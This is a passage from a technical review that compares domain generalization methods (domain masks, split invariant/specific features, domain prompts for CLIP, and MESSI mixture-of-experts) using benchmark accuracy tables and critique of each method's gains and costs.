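Σ mᵢm′ᵢ / Σ (mᵢ + m′ᵢ − mᵢm′ᵢ).

The masks (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1, 0.9) share only their first feature and have an overlap of 0.99 / 2.81 = 0.35. Two copies of the first mask have an overlap of 0.75.

A fourth hospital has no mask, so the model makes one prediction with the features scaled by A's mask probabilities, one with B's and one with C's, then averages the three. Averaging the masks first and predicting once works about as well. Both methods weight the training domains equally, although the original motivation was to draw on the domains most similar to the new image. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried weighting the masks with a domain classifier, which made little difference on unseen domains and clearly reduced accuracy on familiar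 ones.

The table shows mean accuracy on unseen domains, with checkpoints chosen on the training domains.

| Method | PACS, ResNet-18 | PACS, ResNet-50 | DomainNet, ResNet-18 | DomainNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, Adam optimiser | 77.4% | 78.4% | 37.7% | 40.5% |
| ERM, SGD optimiser | – | – | 38.3% | 44.0% |
| Separate output heads | 79.2% | 80.5% | 36.1% | 41.3% |
| Masks, Adam optimiser | 81.5% | 83.4% | 39.0% | 43.6% |

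The masks beat separate heads in every comparison. But with a ResNet-50 on DomainNet, training the ERM baseline with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) improves accuracy more than adding masks does. The PACS baseline is also weak, since ERM with a ResNet-50 reaches 85.5% in DomainBed. The masks only slightly outperform adversarial training. They reach 81.5% on PACS with a ResNet-18, and the supplement by Chattopadhyay and colleagues lists DANN, an adversarial method, at 80.8%.

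It is also unclear whether the masks help because they are domain-specific. Varying the weight on the overlap penalty from 0 to 1 hardly changed accuracy on unseen domains, even though the overlap between some masks fell below 60% at the highest weights. The gain over ERM may come partly from switching features off at random, as dropout does. The comparison doesn't include a single learned mask shared by all domains, which would have tested this.

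The masks specialise on familiar domains. An AlexNet classified 52.4% of paintings correctly with the painting mask, but 43.5% to 48.5% with the mask of another domain. With a ResNet-50, using the correct mask for each DomainNet image gave 65.1% accuracy on familiar domains, compared with 63.8% for the average over masks and 63.9% for ERM. A hospital group could therefore gain a little accuracy at its existing sites, where it knows which mask to use.

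### An invariant half and a specific half

Bui, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization*, put adversarial training and domain prediction in the same model. Their method works as follows:

1. One feature extractor trains against a domain classifier, as in DANN.
2. A second extractor trains to help another classifier predict the domain.
3. A penalty pushes the covariance between the two sets of features towards zero, so that they don't store the same information.
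4. The label classifier receives both sets.
5. A meta-learning step rehearses the move to a new domain. It makes a trial update to the second extractor and the label classifier using all but one training domain, then adjusts them according to the loss on the domain left out.

This design loses the main protection that invariance offers. The label classifier receives the domain-specific features, so nothing prevents it from relying on a misleading stain. On the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, the model scored 10.1%, about the same as ERM. The covariance penalty also doesn't guarantee that the two sets of features are independent. If one feature is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and another is its square, their covariance is zero, yet the first completely determines the second. Bui and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and their lack of a theory of when domain-specific features hurt performance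 in an unseen domain.

To show when domain-specific features can help, they coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits. In each training domain, the background colour identified the digit, and each test digit kept its background colour from one of the training domains. The invariant half alone scored 65.7%, the specific half 70.7%, both halves without meta-learning 80.4% and the full method 89.7%. Combining the two halves works here, but they designed the test domain so that the background would be informative.

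The same ablation on PACS is a fairer test:

| Version | Art | Sketch | Mean of four domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant half | 84.5% | 74.7% | 83.7% |
| Specific half | 85.2% | 72.5% | 83.4% |
| Both halves, no meta-learning | 84.4% | 75.7% | 84.4% |
| Specific half with meta-learning | 87.1% | 74.1% | 84.7% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 78.4% | 86.2% |
| ERM | 84.7% | 79.3% | 85.5% |

Without meta-learning, combining the domain-invariant and domain-specific halves scores 0.7 points higher than the better half alone, but still below ERM. With meta-learning, adding the invariant half to the specific half gains 1.5 points, mostly on sketches, which lack colour and background. The halves seem to complement each other, but the combined model needs meta-learning to beat ERM, and then does so by only 0.7 points.

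Over DomainBed's seven datasets, the full method averaged 67.9%, compared with 66.6% for ERM, 66.1% for DANN and 67.5% for CORAL. Its largest gains over ERM were 2.7 points on OfficeHome and 2.0 on TerraIncognita. CORAL achieves most of the average improvement over ERM without an adversary, a second extractor or meta-learning.

### Half-adversarial embeddings in translation

Haoming Jiang and colleagues use a simpler split as a baseline in *Multi-Domain Neural Machine Translation with Word-Level Adaptive Layer-wise Domain Mixing*. One half of the encoder's embedding is trained to predict the domain, and the other half receives a reversed gradient. They also test each objective on the whole embedding, which allows a comparison with the combination. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over the domains for each language pair.

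| Method | English–German | English–French | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.1 | 46.3 | 26.1 |
| Domain-predicting | 28.1 | 46.3 | 26.1 |
| Adversarial | 26.6 | 46.5 | 25.9 |
| Half of each | 28.3 | 46.4 | 26.0 |
| Domain mixing | 29.0 | 47.2 | 26.8 |

The split embedding beats the better single objective only for English–German, by 0.2 points. For the other two pairs, it scores between the two single objectives. In practice, it avoids most of the loss from picking the wrong objective, but ordinary training does about as well on two of the three pairs. All the test domains also appeared in training.

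Domain mixing, the paper's main method, combines shared and specific knowledge by giving each domain its own weights in the attention layers. The model averages those weights separately for every word, according to how strongly the word is associated with each domain. For example, it can draw on the medical domain's weights for a word like "phenomenon" in a talk. Without domain labels, a network of the same size scored about 1.8 points lower on English–German. Adding the half-adversarial objective to domain mixing lowered the score in three of the four Chinese–English domains.

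### Domain prompts for vision-language models

With CLIP, the model trained on captioned web images, domain information can also go in the text prompt. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and it classifies a picture by comparing the picture's features with those of prompts such as "a photo of a dog". The CoOp method keeps both encoders fixed and replaces the words before the class name with vectors learned from training images.

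*CoDoL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds domain information to these prompts. Each prompt contains 16 learned vectors for the class context, 16 for the domain context, the class name and a domain name, as in "dog cartoon". A small network computes an offset for each domain vector from the image's features, so the prompt changes with the image.

For an image x, the model makes one set of class predictions with each of the K training domains' names and averages them:

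P(y | x) = (1/K) Σ P(y | x, domain j).

If the photo, cartoon and painting prompts give a sketch probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of being a dog, the result is their average, 0.6. As with the masks, every training domain counts equally, however little it resembles the new one. According to the paper, domain labels guide training, but the loss as printed applies the same average to every training image, so it uses the list of domain names but not the image's own domain label.

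The table separates the effect of pretraining from the effect of the prompts. All the models use a ResNet-50. Digits-DG contains four collections of digits.

| Model | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | Digits-DG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, pretrained on ImageNet | 85.7% | 77.4% | 67.5% | 73.8% |
| CLIP, no further training | 90.3% | 76.4% | 66.8% | 56.4% |
| CoOp | 92.3% | 81.9% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| CoDoL without image-based offsets | 92.1% | 83.9% | 74.0% | 73.6% |
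| CoDoL | 94.5% | 86.5% | 76.4% | 77.9% |

On PACS, CLIP scores 4.6 points higher than ERM without any training on PACS images. CoDoL adds another 4.2 points, but CoOp gains 2.0 of those points without using domain information. Replacing CLIP's ResNet-50 with a vision transformer raises its zero-shot accuracy from 90.3% to 95.8%, a larger gain than CoDoL achieves with the ResNet. On the other three datasets, CLIP needs training to compete with ERM, and CoDoL's lead over CoOp is larger, at 4.6 to 4.8 points.

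Much of that lead comes from the offsets. Without them, CoDoL is slightly worse than CoOp on PACS, half a point better on Digits-DG and about two points better on VLCS and OfficeHome. The offsets depend only on the image, so, as with Monteiro's self-modulated model, they may help without representing the domain.

The lead on PACS also depends on prompt length. Zhang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of two lengths, and setting both to 16 worked best on the unseen domains. The other 24 combinations averaged 93.0%, only 0.7 points above CoOp. They report the best combination's 94.5% as the main result, so that figure appears to benefit from a form of oracle selection.

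Naming the domain in a prompt does not reliably help either. In CoDoL's motivating example, adding a domain name to CLIP's fixed prompt raises accuracy on PACS from 90.3% to 93.2%. In a related test, *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) used prompts of the form "a random style of a dog", which helped slightly with a ResNet-50 but generally hurt with vision transformers, especially on VLCS. *Domain-Invariant Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach, training prompts to obscure the domain while keeping the classes distinct, and also reports better results than CoOp on PACS and a smaller version of DomainNet. A gain over CoOp is therefore not evidence that a prompt should contain domain information.

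### Invariance within groups of domains

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (June 2026) proposes a hybrid that changes which domains have to match. It observes that each extra domain adds another constraint on an invariant model. If the features must match exactly across domains within each class, adding domains can never increase the information those features can carry about the label.

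The method, MESSI, sends the image's features through six small networks called experts. A router sets how much each expert contributes for each image. If one expert handles many tumour patches from hospitals A and B but few from C, training pushes its tumour features to match mainly between A and B. Other losses make the router use only a few experts per image but all of them overall, and these losses also keep the experts' features different from one another.

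The most useful comparison holds the architecture fixed on PACS:

| Training of the same experts | Accuracy on unseen domains |
|---|---|
| No matching | 89.1% |
| Matching across all domains | 87.1% |
| Matching across random subsets | 87.0% |
| Router-selected matching, no routing losses | 89.0% |
| Full method | 90.9% |

Matching everything lowers accuracy by two points, a drop similar to those from invariance elsewhere on PACS. Letting the router choose avoids this drop, but accuracy exceeds that of the unmatched experts only when loss terms make the routing decisive and balanced. On four DomainBed datasets, the full method averaged 66.2%, compared with 61.9% for ERM with the same pretrained transformer and 64.2% for an earlier mixture of experts.

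*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) combines roughly invariant features from a large pretrained model with the raw image intensities, which vary by domain. Ordinary training on both doesn't generalise, because the intensities predict the training labels so well that the model makes little use of the invariant features. The paper's method hides random channels during training so that the model can't depend on any one of them.

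### Are the gains worth the extra settings?

Methods vary widely in how many settings they add. The masks add one loss weight, whose value barely affects accuracy, and take about as long to train as ERM. They are therefore worth trying when domain labels are available, particularly if the model will also be used at the hospitals that supplied the training data.

Bui's method has three loss weights, plus the usual settings of an adversarial classifier and a meta-learning procedure. The weights may need little tuning, since Bui and colleagues set all three to 1 on every dataset. Memory use is a bigger problem. They report that the covariance penalty pushed it to around 30 GB with a ResNet-50 on PACS, which is hard to justify for a gain of 0.4 points over CORAL.

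MESSI's complexity is the best justified, because it beats both full matching and no matching in the same architecture. But it adds four loss weights, and its most accurate version takes 12 times as long to train as ERM with a ResNet-50. A faster version takes about four times as long as ERM and averages 64.3%, almost the same as the earlier mixture of experts.
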